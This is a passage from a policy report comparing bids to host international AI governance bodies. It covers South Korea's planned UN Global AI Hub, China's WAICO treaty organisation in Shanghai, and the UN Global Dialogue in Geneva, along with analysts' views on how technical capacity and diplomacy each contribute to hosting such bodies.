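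South Korea's plans support this criticism. Koo's 2025 argument depended on American software. The science ministry's budget proposal for 2027 includes 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips, about 41% of its proposed AI spending, according to figures from 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. If the hub used those chips, it would be as exposed to American export controls as Japan's Noetra project.

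The agencies may have meant only that South Korea could store their data under its own law and run Korean models on it, so they would not have to send it to an American or Chinese company. That is an advantage, provided the hub's rules also protect the data from the South Korean government and companies. Cha has said that designing global standards with UN agencies will create opportunities for Korean AI firms. Breeze in Busan recommends keeping the hub well separated from industrial promotion, because partners might otherwise suspect that it exists to serve the host's companies.

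### What remains unsigned and unfunded

By early December 2026 South Korea had not announced a headquarters agreement for the hub. Without one, or some other legal arrangement, it is unclear whether the hub will be an organisation in its own right or a campus where each agency keeps its separate status. The difference affects immunity, hiring, and ownership of any shared models and data.

In late May the South Korean government was also still negotiating with the UN over how many people the agencies would send and what share of the hub's staff would be Korean. If most are Korean officials and researchers, the agencies will have less influence over the hub's daily work, even if it carries their names.

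In April the National Assembly approved a supplementary budget with 500 million won (a few hundred thousand dollars) for selecting the hub's site, according to ETNews's *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동* (2026). For 2027 the science ministry has placed the hub in a 1.17 trillion won category called "AI inclusive society", which also pays for expanding AI-focused universities and creating graduate schools. There is no published figure for the hub alone.

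The whole category is about 12% of the 9.4 trillion won that the ministry wants to spend on AI. About 59% would go to developing top-level models and technology, including chips. The total was still 9.4 trillion won after the National Assembly's session of 2 December, according to the ZDNet Korea report *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). South Korea may therefore have enough money for the hub, but its budget does not yet show a commitment to fund it for several years.

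The hub's work also needs defining. In March, Breeze in Busan asked what would happen in South Korea that was not already happening elsewhere, since the ITU runs a large programme on AI for development from Geneva. The article suggested that the hub might become a training centre or a set of smaller offices rather than a large resident institution. The three tasks in the May statement partly answer its question. Trying out tools with several agencies and development banks in one place could be new, but writing guidelines and exchanging data would overlap with existing work.

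### Incheon, Goyang and the choice of a city

South Korea's government has not yet published an agreement with the agencies, but it is already choosing a site and plans to invite bids from local governments. In late November, Incheon expected the call for bids to open in December, proposals to be due in January and a decision to follow around February 2027, according to 김 of iNews24.

Incheon bases its bid mainly on Songdo, where the Green Climate Fund has its headquarters. The city says 15 international organisations work there within walking distance of one another (The Asia Business Daily, *Incheon City Holds Meeting of International Organization Representatives*, 2026). The city also wants to let the hub test AI at its airport and port. It has brought the companies that run them into its preparations, along with universities, research institutes and the local chamber of commerce.

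Goyang, a city north-west of Seoul, is offering KINTEX, the country's largest exhibition and convention centre. The city says the hub could use offices and meeting rooms there immediately. The airport is about 40 minutes away and Seoul's main station 18 minutes by express train, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Goyang City to Pursue Hosting of UN Global AI Hub* (2026). Goyang also advertises "AI for Peace", because it lies near the border with North Korea, and hopes to add training in AI law.

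Both cities describe a more ambitious institution than the one in the May statement. Incheon's mayor called the hub a platform for setting global AI standards and ethical norms, and Goyang expects it to develop international regulations. The agencies have agreed only to work on guidelines and technical standards, mostly to help developing countries adopt AI. The published plans give the hub no power to impose rules on governments or companies.

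On the available evidence, Incheon seems the stronger candidate for a general secretariat, because foreign staff and their families can use services that other organisations already rely on. The government may still want to spread investment around the country, and Breeze in Busan suggests that some functions could go elsewhere, such as maritime AI to the port city of Busan. The agencies' own preferences are not public. If they have no say, the government could choose a city that suits its regional policy and then find that the agencies' employees do not want to move there.

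### How the two bids compare

| | Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Seat of a new global regulator | AI work of existing UN agencies |
| Main offer | Research, companies, a £100 million taskforce and a summit | A plan for shared AI work, a campus, technology and an undisclosed contribution |
| Who decided | Britain on its institute; governments at Bletchley on the report | The agencies on the letter and joint statement; South Korea on the APEC centre and the city |
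| Results by December 2026 | First summit, report secretariat, working institute, coordination of the network | Non-binding letter, joint statement, acknowledgement by APEC leaders |
| Still missing | The regulator | Headquarters agreement, site, agreed staffing and a separate published budget |

Britain needed partners willing to attend a summit and support a report, while South Korea needed the backing of the leaders of a few agencies. Both could move quickly because they did not have to win over a majority of the world's governments in a vote like the ones on the Green Climate Fund or the Arms Trade Treaty. South Korea may still need wider approval if the agencies want to transfer permanent posts or large sums, because member states control the agencies' budgets.

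Institutional capacity made the clearest difference for Britain. Its AI industry was about the same size in June and November 2023, but between those months the government organised a summit and turned its taskforce into a testing institute that could immediately supply a secretariat. Britain's technical strength helped indirectly, because its companies and researchers gave the institute people to recruit and good access to developers.

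The South Korean case supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In September 2025 Koo could already cite the country's factories, chips and technology companies. Six months later these had changed little, but South Korea had added a task force under the prime minister, a detailed proposal and direct talks with the agencies. The timing fits the officials' claim that the plan mattered. The agencies' shortage of money could explain their interest just as well, since a government offering free space and AI specialists might have found willing partners even with a mediocre plan.

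Neither bid shows that a host needs a frontier model. South Korea had no frontier developer when the agencies signed, and is only now budgeting for models that could compete with the leading ones. The hub's stated tasks mostly involve applying AI in areas such as health, food and climate.

There is even less sign that corporate AI adoption helped South Korea win. The officials who explained why it had won did not mention how many of its firms use AI. In the *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2026), the president did promise that South Korea would use AI faster than any other country, and he described its companies and citizens as the quickest to embrace new technology. But he was speaking to business leaders whose investment he wanted, two months after the agencies had joined the May statement.

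## Shanghai and Geneva as seats of AI governance

Britain and South Korea sought a role in AI governance without having a frontier developer at home. China, which has some of the world's strongest AI developers, became the host of a new treaty organisation, WAICO, in July 2026. Ten days before the signing in Shanghai, the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Switzerland, a country with no frontier developer.

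### From Li Qiang's proposal to the signing

Premier Li Qiang of China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, and suggested the city as its headquarters. President Xi Jinping took the idea to the APEC summit in Gyeongju on 1 November (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Xi hoped the organisation would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, rules and technical standards. At the same summit, South Korea was acknowledged as host of an Asia-Pacific AI centre. The United States skipped the leaders' part of the summit (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

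By June 2026 China had invited about 40 countries to be founding members and had sent out the final draft of the treaty, according to the Chinese trade publication 通信世界's *我国将设立世界人工智能合作组织，总部设在上海* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that no country had formally announced it would join until the day of the signing ceremony. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July, along with representatives of 28 other countries, ten days short of a year after Li's speech.

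Eight more countries signed within weeks. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, and by November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

### What the members agreed to

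According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), the agreement places WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai and commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter. However, WAICO is outside the UN system. Its stated purpose includes global AI governance and cooperation between countries.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. RCC is a regional telecommunications body to which six of WAICO's founding members belong. According to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, WAICO's three priorities would be to train people and share technology with developing countries, to match countries that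 need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work, including the Global Digital Compact.

Membership carries few obligations. Members are to treat one another as sovereign equals, and joining does not affect their cooperation with anyone else. According to 第一财经, WAICO will also not place unnecessary limits on any country's AI development. These terms make it easy for governments to join, but WAICO will probably influence AI through standards, training and trade rather than binding rules. Its listed functions do not include inspections of frontier developers.

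According to 第一财经, the treaty covers WAICO's aims, principles, functions, organs, decision procedure and membership. Neither that account nor the foreign ministry's summary mentions how members will share the costs or how many must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The funding terms will matter a great deal for WAICO's independence, because if China both hosts the secretariat and pays for most of it, the organisation will lack the protection from its host that Jenks recommended in 1945.

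A state that signs a treaty usually still has to ratify or accept it. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and would work to bring the organisation into operation (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Russia's government also accepted the agreement in November. Under its decree, the foreign ministry must notify the Chinese government (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). This suggests that China keeps the official record of which states have joined, as the UN Secretary-General does for many multilateral treaties.

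WAICO had 38 signatories in late 2026, and at least two had completed domestic approval. It was further along than South Korea's Global AI Hub, which had only non-binding statements, but it was not yet a working organisation.

### Why Shanghai?

通信世界 gives three reasons for choosing Shanghai: its concentration of AI companies, its research resources and its frequent international exchanges. The city's 2026 conference is some evidence of these exchanges. It drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, and 432 of the speakers came from abroad, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

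No other city competed with Shanghai, though. China proposed the organisation, suggested the seat, circulated the draft and chose whom to invite. Governments that liked the idea but preferred Jakarta or Brasília could not vote for them, whereas the Green Climate Fund's board voted on its host in 2012. The three reasons are therefore the host's own claims, and the signatures do not show that other governments found them persuasive. Cities may later compete for branch offices. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has already offered to host one for Central Asia, according to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's site.

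China's case for having the organisation at all is more developed. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, argues that AI governance is fragmented, lags behind the technology and badly under-represents developing countries. The last complaint is hard to dismiss, because the network of institutes that test advanced AI has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America.

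China also has AI resources to share with other countries. At the conference Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, a weather-warning system for 30 nations, and cooperation centres with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, Caixin Global reports. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked there for broader access to advanced models and computing power. China can meet such a request directly because it has leading AI developers, whereas Switzerland cannot. But China made these promises itself and could keep them even if WAICO never opened.

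### Who signed and who stayed away

AsiaOne, drawing on Reuters, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the first signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. No G7 country is among the signatories named in July or the eight that followed, so WAICO lacks the United States, the other leading AI power, and most of the largest rich economies.

The list of founders partly reflects whom China asked, so the absence of these seven does not necessarily mean that they all refused. 通信世界 reports invitations to countries in South-East Asia, Central Asia, Latin America, Africa and Eurasia, but mentions none to North America or Western Europe. China may have expected refusals and wanted to avoid the embarrassment, or it may have wanted a membership of developing countries from the start.

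Signing the WAICO agreement does not show that a country has taken China's side. Kazakhstan signed in July 2026, a month after it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Other signatories are spreading their risks too. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Cameroon, another founding member, is testing a small model for civil servants that runs on an IBM mainframe. The article, published three days before Tanzania signed, also quotes Nkundwe Mwasaga, the head of Tanzania's ICT commission, as saying that "America leads the pack" and that China is just catching up. Mwasaga is developing a national model on which local start-ups can build with either country's technology.

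A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese AI diplomacy promises partnership but leaves countries dependent on Chinese infrastructure and "substandard" technical standards. The spokesperson represents China's main rival, and other governments could make the same complaint about American technology, especially after the June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. China's embassy in Washington replied that AI "is not the exclusive domain of any single major country".

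Some of the distrust comes from people with no stake in the rivalry. Capelouto met officials in Geneva who were wary of Chinese models because the developers had not disclosed their training data and studies had found a slant towards Beijing's views on sensitive topics. These concerns are about the models, but a secretariat in Shanghai would face them too if it promoted those models to its members.

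The technology analyst Kyle Chan makes a different criticism, that China's AI diplomacy is symbolically significant but has little substance. The evidence on WAICO so far fits his view, though its treaty is only four months old, which is too soon to expect much. His view will be easier to judge once WAICO has a budget, a staff and a first set of standards.

China can also influence standards without hosting a governance body. Capelouto writes that Chinese firms have helped shape UN standards for facial recognition, and that China led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, which all the major car-making powers backed. For the driving rules, China supplied expertise to an existing body, and countries that would not join WAICO accepted the rules.

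### What Switzerland offers

Switzerland's main asset is Geneva's diplomatic network; it does not offer models or large amounts of computing power. Most states already have permanent missions in Geneva, and the ITU and many other UN agencies work there. This network helped Switzerland win the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat in 2015. States can send diplomats who already live in Geneva to AI meetings there, which matters most to small states that could not afford a separate delegation.

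Geneva hosted three UN meetings in one week of July 2026, so a delegate could attend them all on one trip. The Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. The AI for Good Global Summit, which the ITU organises with 50 other UN agencies and co-convenes with the Swiss government, ran from 7 to 10 July, and a UN forum on the information society lasted all week. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends keeping the Dialogue next to the ITU's events because this saves money and brings a ready-made audience, provided that safeguards limit companies' influence.

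Switzerland's other asset is its neutrality. The country belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, and no Swiss company competes with American and Chinese developers at the frontier. American and Chinese officials can therefore meet in Geneva without either side appearing to accept the other's leadership, which would be difficult in Shanghai or Washington. This reputation for neutrality helps only if both governments want to meet.

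In July, China sent a large delegation of officials and executives, while the heads of the American frontier laboratories and prominent Trump administration officials stayed away, according to Capelouto. One floor below the main stage, Chinese speakers recommended open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere at a meeting of the Group of Friends of Global Governance, a Chinese-led alliance. A neutral host does not prevent great powers from using the venue for their own campaigns, and when one rival stays away, the other has more room to do so.

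However, the American companies Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented in Geneva. The ITU also launched an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members, including the heads of Nvidia and Amazon, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and heads of state from countries such as Rwanda and Estonia. It first met on 8 July, during the summit. Geneva can thus bring together people who control the technology even though none of them works for a Swiss frontier developer, but they attend by choice and have no obligation to the host.

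### The first Global Dialogue

The August 2025 General Assembly resolution that created the Dialogue set Geneva as its location for 2026 and New York for 2027 (潘, 2025, *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*). Switzerland did not win it in a contest with other hosts. Iraq, speaking for the main group of developing countries, and Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the benefits for developing countries.

Tanner and colleagues write that the meeting at the Palexpo exhibition centre was the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. Six months of consultations had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first among the topics, while most of the other groups put safety first. The difference helps to explain WAICO's appeal, since it promises its members training and access to technology.

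The sessions covered four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The UN's scientific panel presented its first report, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Guterres called for a global system of AI governance and for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

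The main idea from the meeting was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives and help them use compatible standards. Costa Rica suggested reaching minimum compatibility by 2027. Chatham House says this could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and common ways of reporting incidents. It thinks the approach could help countries outside the main rivalry but cannot bind the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica or WAICO.

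Geneva's position is also less secure than Shanghai's. WAICO's treaty names Shanghai as its seat, whereas the Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session, in New York, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. After that, governments will have to decide whether the Dialogue continues and where.

Switzerland is also organising an AI summit in Geneva, which will take place seven weeks after the Dialogue meets in New York. The Swiss government will have more control over the theme and guest list than it had in July 2026, but only for that one meeting.

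### Co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis

The Dialogue's co-chairs do not have to come from the host country. In Geneva they were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. For the New York meeting, the president of the General Assembly chose the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Both pairs follow the Assembly's rule of balance between developed and developing countries. Neither El Salvador nor Saint Kitts and Nevis would have been chosen for technical strength.

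The rule alone does not explain why the president of the Assembly chose these four countries. The United States and China could have met it together, since the UN generally classes China as a developing country. They have the most capable models, but as co-chairs of the Dialogue they might have been unable to agree on a summary. The president chose countries outside the US-China rivalry, and the reasons for picking each of them are not on record. The quality of a country's ambassador and its acceptability to other states probably counted for more than anything a composite index measures.

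### The United States and the UN

The United States has the most capable models and most of the world's AI computing power. Its government also has the kind of access to models that an international testing body would want. The American testing institute has evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release, according to Tanner and colleagues.

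The US government does not want the UN to govern AI. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that the United States was alone in this position and then missed the launch. Yet the General Assembly had adopted the Dialogue's founding resolution by consensus a month earlier.

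The Trump administration opposes a global AI body because it believes that international bodies tend to favour burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. It would rather spread American standards by exporting American technology. Kratsios also dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI, one of the main arguments for a global body, as an "ideological fixation".

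This is current policy and could change. The first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found an international AI partnership in 2020. Under President Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley statement and led a General Assembly resolution on AI. American models were at the frontier throughout, so the change in policy did not come from a change in capability.

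Despite its opposition to the UN, the United States is willing to lead on AI, but in groups it organises itself and on subjects such as supply chains. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and by the end of its second summit, in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the EU. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. That total of 35 is close to WAICO's 38, though a joint statement commits governments to less than a treaty does.

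The United States participates in a limited way at the UN. A senior adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke for it in Geneva and emphasised adoption and economic growth. In May 2027 the Dialogue will move to New York, so the United States will be the host country of a forum whose governing role it rejects, because decisions in the 1940s put the UN's headquarters there.

A country's AI capability does little for an international body if its government is unwilling to cooperate. Wherever the Dialogue meets, the UN needs the US government's agreement to use American test results, inspect American data centres or bind American developers. CSIS concludes that the American rejection makes the Dialogue much less relevant in the near term, and that China appears ready to fill the gap. If so, the policy may undermine one of the administration's aims, countering Chinese influence in such bodies. Its defenders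 could answer that a forum without the leading AI power has little influence worth contesting.

### What a few cases can establish

| | Shanghai | Geneva | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body or meeting | WAICO | Global Dialogue, 2026 | Global Dialogue, 2027 |
| Who chose the place | China, in the treaty it drafted | UN General Assembly | UN General Assembly |
| Frontier developers in the host country | Yes | No | Yes |
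| Host government's attitude | Proposed the body | Supportive | Opposes a governing role for the UN |
| Participation | 38 signatories by November 2026 | All 193 UN members | Open to all UN members |
| Who leads | China, as founder and host | Ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia | Ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis |

Geneva's example is enough to show that a country can host a worldwide forum on AI without a frontier developer. The United States has the best developers, but its government does not want to lead the UN's work. These examples provide little evidence about what a country would need to host or lead a body that tests models or inspects data centres, because the Dialogue does neither.

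Shanghai is harder to interpret. China's models and training places probably made WAICO more attractive, but China also has loans, trade and long-standing political ties with many of the signatories, and these would have helped it to found almost any organisation. Separating the effects would require a state with China's diplomatic weight but a weak AI industry to have founded a similar body, and none has.

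The participation figures don't show which seat has more support. Attending a UN meeting requires little of a government, and every member is entitled to come, whereas joining WAICO means signing a treaty with a Chinese host. Thirty-eight signatures could therefore reflect a stronger commitment than 193 seats at a UN meeting, or they could reflect how little the treaty requires. Contributions to WAICO's budget from members other than China would be better evidence, as would a decision by governments to renew the Dialogue after 2027.

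## How analysts weigh technical capacity against diplomatic factors

China had both strong AI developers and long-standing political ties when it founded WAICO, so that case cannot show which mattered more. Several analysts have tried to weigh technical capacity against diplomacy, but most write about "AI leadership" or national power rather than the choice of a host country, so their claims need checking against what governments have decided.

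### Hüsch's five factors

The clearest case for putting capacity first comes from Hüsch (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be an AI Leader*, a paper for a symposium on EU and Japanese economic security. Pia Hüsch names five factors:

1. economic power and a strong private sector
2. innovation and thought leadership
3. adoption, in public services as well as companies
4. regulation and governance
5. tech diplomacy

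Hüsch considers economic power the most important factor, partly because it supports others, such as innovation, by paying for data centres, chips and researchers. To show the scale of spending, she cites Stargate, an American data-centre project with a budget of $500 billion. The EU's position shows that a country needs companies that can keep talented people and finance infrastructure, as well as a big market. Britain, Germany and Japan have good researchers but struggle to find the capital to expand their start-ups, which may then move abroad or, like DeepMind, sell to an American company.

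AI adoption matters because countries benefit from AI only when people use it well, and a small digital state such as Estonia may use it better than a large one. But Hüsch argues that adoption alone cannot make a country a leader, because a country that only adopts AI "remains a consumer of AI technologies, not a developer or innovator".

Hüsch calls diplomacy fragile because it gives way under outside pressure. Britain started the AI summits, yet in 2025 it joined the United States in not signing the Paris summit's declaration. Many saw this as a concession to the Trump administration. Diplomacy can improve relations, but she thinks it cannot make a country an AI leader without another strength, such as China's economic power.

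The founding of WAICO fits this argument, because China could offer members training, models and infrastructure that a poorer country with equally good diplomats could not. Britain's experience also fits, since its testing institute has given it a more lasting role than the summits did. But British diplomacy in this case relied on institutional capacity, which is not one of the five factors. Hüsch mentions British safety work only briefly, as something that may give the public confidence to adopt AI.

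Host selections fit this pattern less well. Money helped some bidders, but the amounts were small, such as South Korea's early $2.1 million for the Green Climate Fund. Most mid-sized states could afford that, even if their economies could not support a project like Stargate.

### Leicht's $500 billion estimate

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a more drastic argument in an interview with Reed (2026). He says that even a lead of a few months could become decisive, because a country with better AI would develop better products sooner and use the results to improve them again. Countries without frontier AI would then lose their "seat at the table", as the interview's introduction puts it. They would have little to bargain with, and could do little to stop a dominant power that wanted their land or a military base.

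The June 2026 order against Anthropic strengthened Leicht's concern. In *The Moonshot*, written while Fable 5 was unavailable, Leicht (2026) points out that the US government cut off its allies as a side effect of a domestic security decision. He reasons that if frontier AI is decisive and access to American models is unreliable, a country can be safe only with its own frontier model. No middle power could afford one alone, so he estimates what a group of democracies would have to spend over four years.

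| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies' teams and technology | $25 billion |
| Computing power to use before the new data centres open | $25 billion |
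| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht rounds the total to $500 billion. He says he is not an expert on chips or data centres and trusts only the order of magnitude. He expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

The most likely early members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. The United States could also stop the project by blocking chip exports, so members would have to threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. Leicht thinks the governments could afford the project but predicts they won't pursue it, because their treasuries would be borrowing for a speculative venture with no clear customers.

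Every UN member could attend the Dialogue in Geneva, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, so the claim about a seat at the table is wrong so far if taken literally. But Leicht is concerned with how the US government and a few companies decide who may use the best models. There the evidence supports him, since the EU's long diplomatic experience did not protect its access to Mythos in June.

A joint frontier model would make its owners more secure, but it would not necessarily win them more votes to host an international headquarters. The choice of where to build the model would also be partly political. Leicht expects it to require difficult negotiations and would spread the work over several cities.

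### Competing on the use of AI

Four months before *The Moonshot*, Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argued for a cheaper strategy in *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026). They contend that middle powers cannot win the race to build frontier AI but can compete, and even lead, in adapting it to their governments and economies. Unlike the poorest countries, middle powers already have the industries and civil services that AI could transform.

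The paper leaves open four questions on which its strategy depends, according to the summary from the Foundation for American Innovation, which published the paper. How can a country secure lasting access to foreign models? How should it reorganise its public sector? Which bottleneck in the AI economy could it occupy? And how can it support its citizens if income shifts from workers to owners of capital, and from its own economy to the countries that build AI?

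A bottleneck is a step that others cannot easily avoid. In the interview with Reed, Leicht gives the example of medicine. An American model may design a drug, but someone still has to test it and build the factory. A country that is good at testing and manufacturing drugs has something to trade for access.

The February paper warns middle powers against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives", and by June Leicht was working out what such a solution would cost. The two positions are compatible because they apply to different circumstances. Importing and adapting American models is far cheaper than a sovereign solution as long as the United States sells them on tolerable terms. If it stops, middle powers will have no models to adapt. *The Moonshot* still calls integration with the American AI industry the best option, but the June order made Leicht take the possibility of a cutoff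 more seriously.

Leicht rejects the compromise of a national company that stays a few months behind the frontier. If the United States restricts its best models, such a company will be too far behind to help and will have less to copy. If access stays open, the country could import something better. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. That is a real danger when the only plan the essay describes as adequate is one Leicht expects governments to reject. He would presumably answer with the February strategy, which one country can start alone.

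Leicht and Ball use "lead" to mean using AI better than other countries do. They do not claim that this would attract an international headquarters, and no known host selection has been decided by how well a country uses AI.

### Tran's technological swing states

Other analysts think a country's position between the great powers can matter as much as its capacity. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) uses the term "technological swing states" for countries with real technical ability and ties to both the United States and China, but without the power to impose rules on others.

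Ha-Chi Tran argues that trust in AI has to come from procedures such as certification, audits and disclosure rules, because even someone with full access to a large model may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer, and companies and governments keep many details secret. Drug regulators similarly approve medicines on the basis of trials, without always knowing exactly how the medicines work. Because the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI, a capable third country might gain influence by doing the checking or by translating between their rules.

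Tran describes three ways of using this position.

- South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it is also an American ally. When US export controls threatened Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, it obtained waivers that gave the companies time to adjust.
- Singapore aligns selectively, working with the United States, China and the EU on separate issues. Industry groups have used its 2019 framework for AI governance as a template.
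- India acts as a broker of ideas. As chair of the G20 in 2023, it shifted discussion of AI from security towards development and inclusion.

Tran acknowledges that the work covers only three countries, leaving out others such as Canada, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and includes little about the EU or companies. Tran also acknowledges using network theory as a way of thinking, without measuring any country's position. Tran does not claim that the three governments planned these strategies or that a more central position always brings more influence.

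Some recent events fit the theory. India hosted the 2026 AI summit, and South Korea is co-chairing the UN Dialogue. South Korean officials say that UN agencies liked the idea of sharing data without depending on either power. But Saint Kitts and Nevis also co-chairs the Dialogue and has no comparable technology, and none of the main AI bodies is based in Singapore, Tran's best example of a certifier. For these roles, being acceptable to many governments seems to matter more than the technical half of Tran's definition.

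The case for certification is also still mostly theoretical. None of Tran's examples is an audit of a frontier model that both American and Chinese authorities accepted. An auditor needs access to the model, and Anthropic denied Britain's institute such access in September. South Korea's waivers are good evidence of bargaining power over chips, but they depended on the US government, which signalled in 2025 that it might revoke them.

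Countries may also find it harder to avoid choosing between the two powers. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that would tell governments that membership of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, but Brookings thinks WAICO is the immediate target. Kazakhstan has signed up to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so the draft shows only that American officials have considered making countries choose.

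### Chatham House's four strategies

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats a position between the US and China as one of several options. It proposes four strategies for gaining more control over AI, none of which would make a country fully independent.

| Strategy | What the country does | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan | Picks the wrong niche or loses the company to a foreign buyer |
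| Align | Commits to the United States or China in return for access | United Arab Emirates | The larger partner changes its priorities |
| Share | Pools money, research and rules with other countries | EU | Members do not trust one another or keep to a common policy |
| Hedge | Combines suppliers and builds its own systems for critical uses | Japan, Singapore | High costs, and suspicion from several sides |

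Each strategy has conditions. Chatham House advises countries that align to put the terms in writing and keep enough experts to evaluate foreign systems, so that these countries can end the arrangement if the terms get worse. Sharing works best when members face a common threat and can enforce joint decisions, which may be easier for a few Nordic or Gulf states than for the whole EU. Hedging suits countries that have the resources to manage several suppliers and face no immediate security threat.

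The clearest cases of technical leverage without diplomatic standing come from specialisation. Taiwan is home to the world's largest contract chipmaker, but it is not a member of the UN and has no realistic prospect of hosting a UN body, however much its chips improve.

A country can be chosen to host an international AI summit even when its alignment with a major power might cast doubt on its neutrality. The United Arab Emirates is due to hold the 2028 AI summit, although it joined the US-based Stargate project as its first international partner. Governments may be more cautious about a permanent seat than about a summit that lasts only a few days.

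Chatham House also suggests that energy may give middle powers their greatest leverage, because a shortage of electricity could be the main limit on AI by 2030. A plentiful supply would help a country attract data centres or a joint developer of frontier models, but an ordinary secretariat needs little more electricity than any other office.

Chatham House concludes that economic size, military capacity and diplomatic reach "still matter greatly", but that chipmaking, cheap energy or leadership in regulation can also raise a country's standing. This is plausible, but it does not help much in choosing between a bidder that is strong in chipmaking and one that is strong in diplomacy.

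### Legitimacy and the participation of poorer countries

Just Security's *It's Not Just Technology*, published a month after the Bletchley summit, says that leadership requires excellence in technology, domestic use, regulation and moral legitimacy. A state has to convince its own citizens and the rest of the world that its approach to AI is moral. States that succeed will have an advantage in setting the rules, and technology may not be the most important of these requirements.

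The article describes China as already competing for this kind of recognition, at a time when most international initiatives excluded it. It recommends that Western countries respond with better regulation and by showing what AI can do for people. The article's pro-Western position illustrates a problem with judging hosts by their legitimacy, since governments disagree about who has it. Johnson found that established democracies host most global organisations, but these countries also tend to be rich, so the finding may not show that moral standing helps.

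Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, focus on participation. They define the Global Majority as countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. They argue that economic power and power over governance reinforce each other, because countries that own the technology write the rules, and the rules then help them keep their lead.

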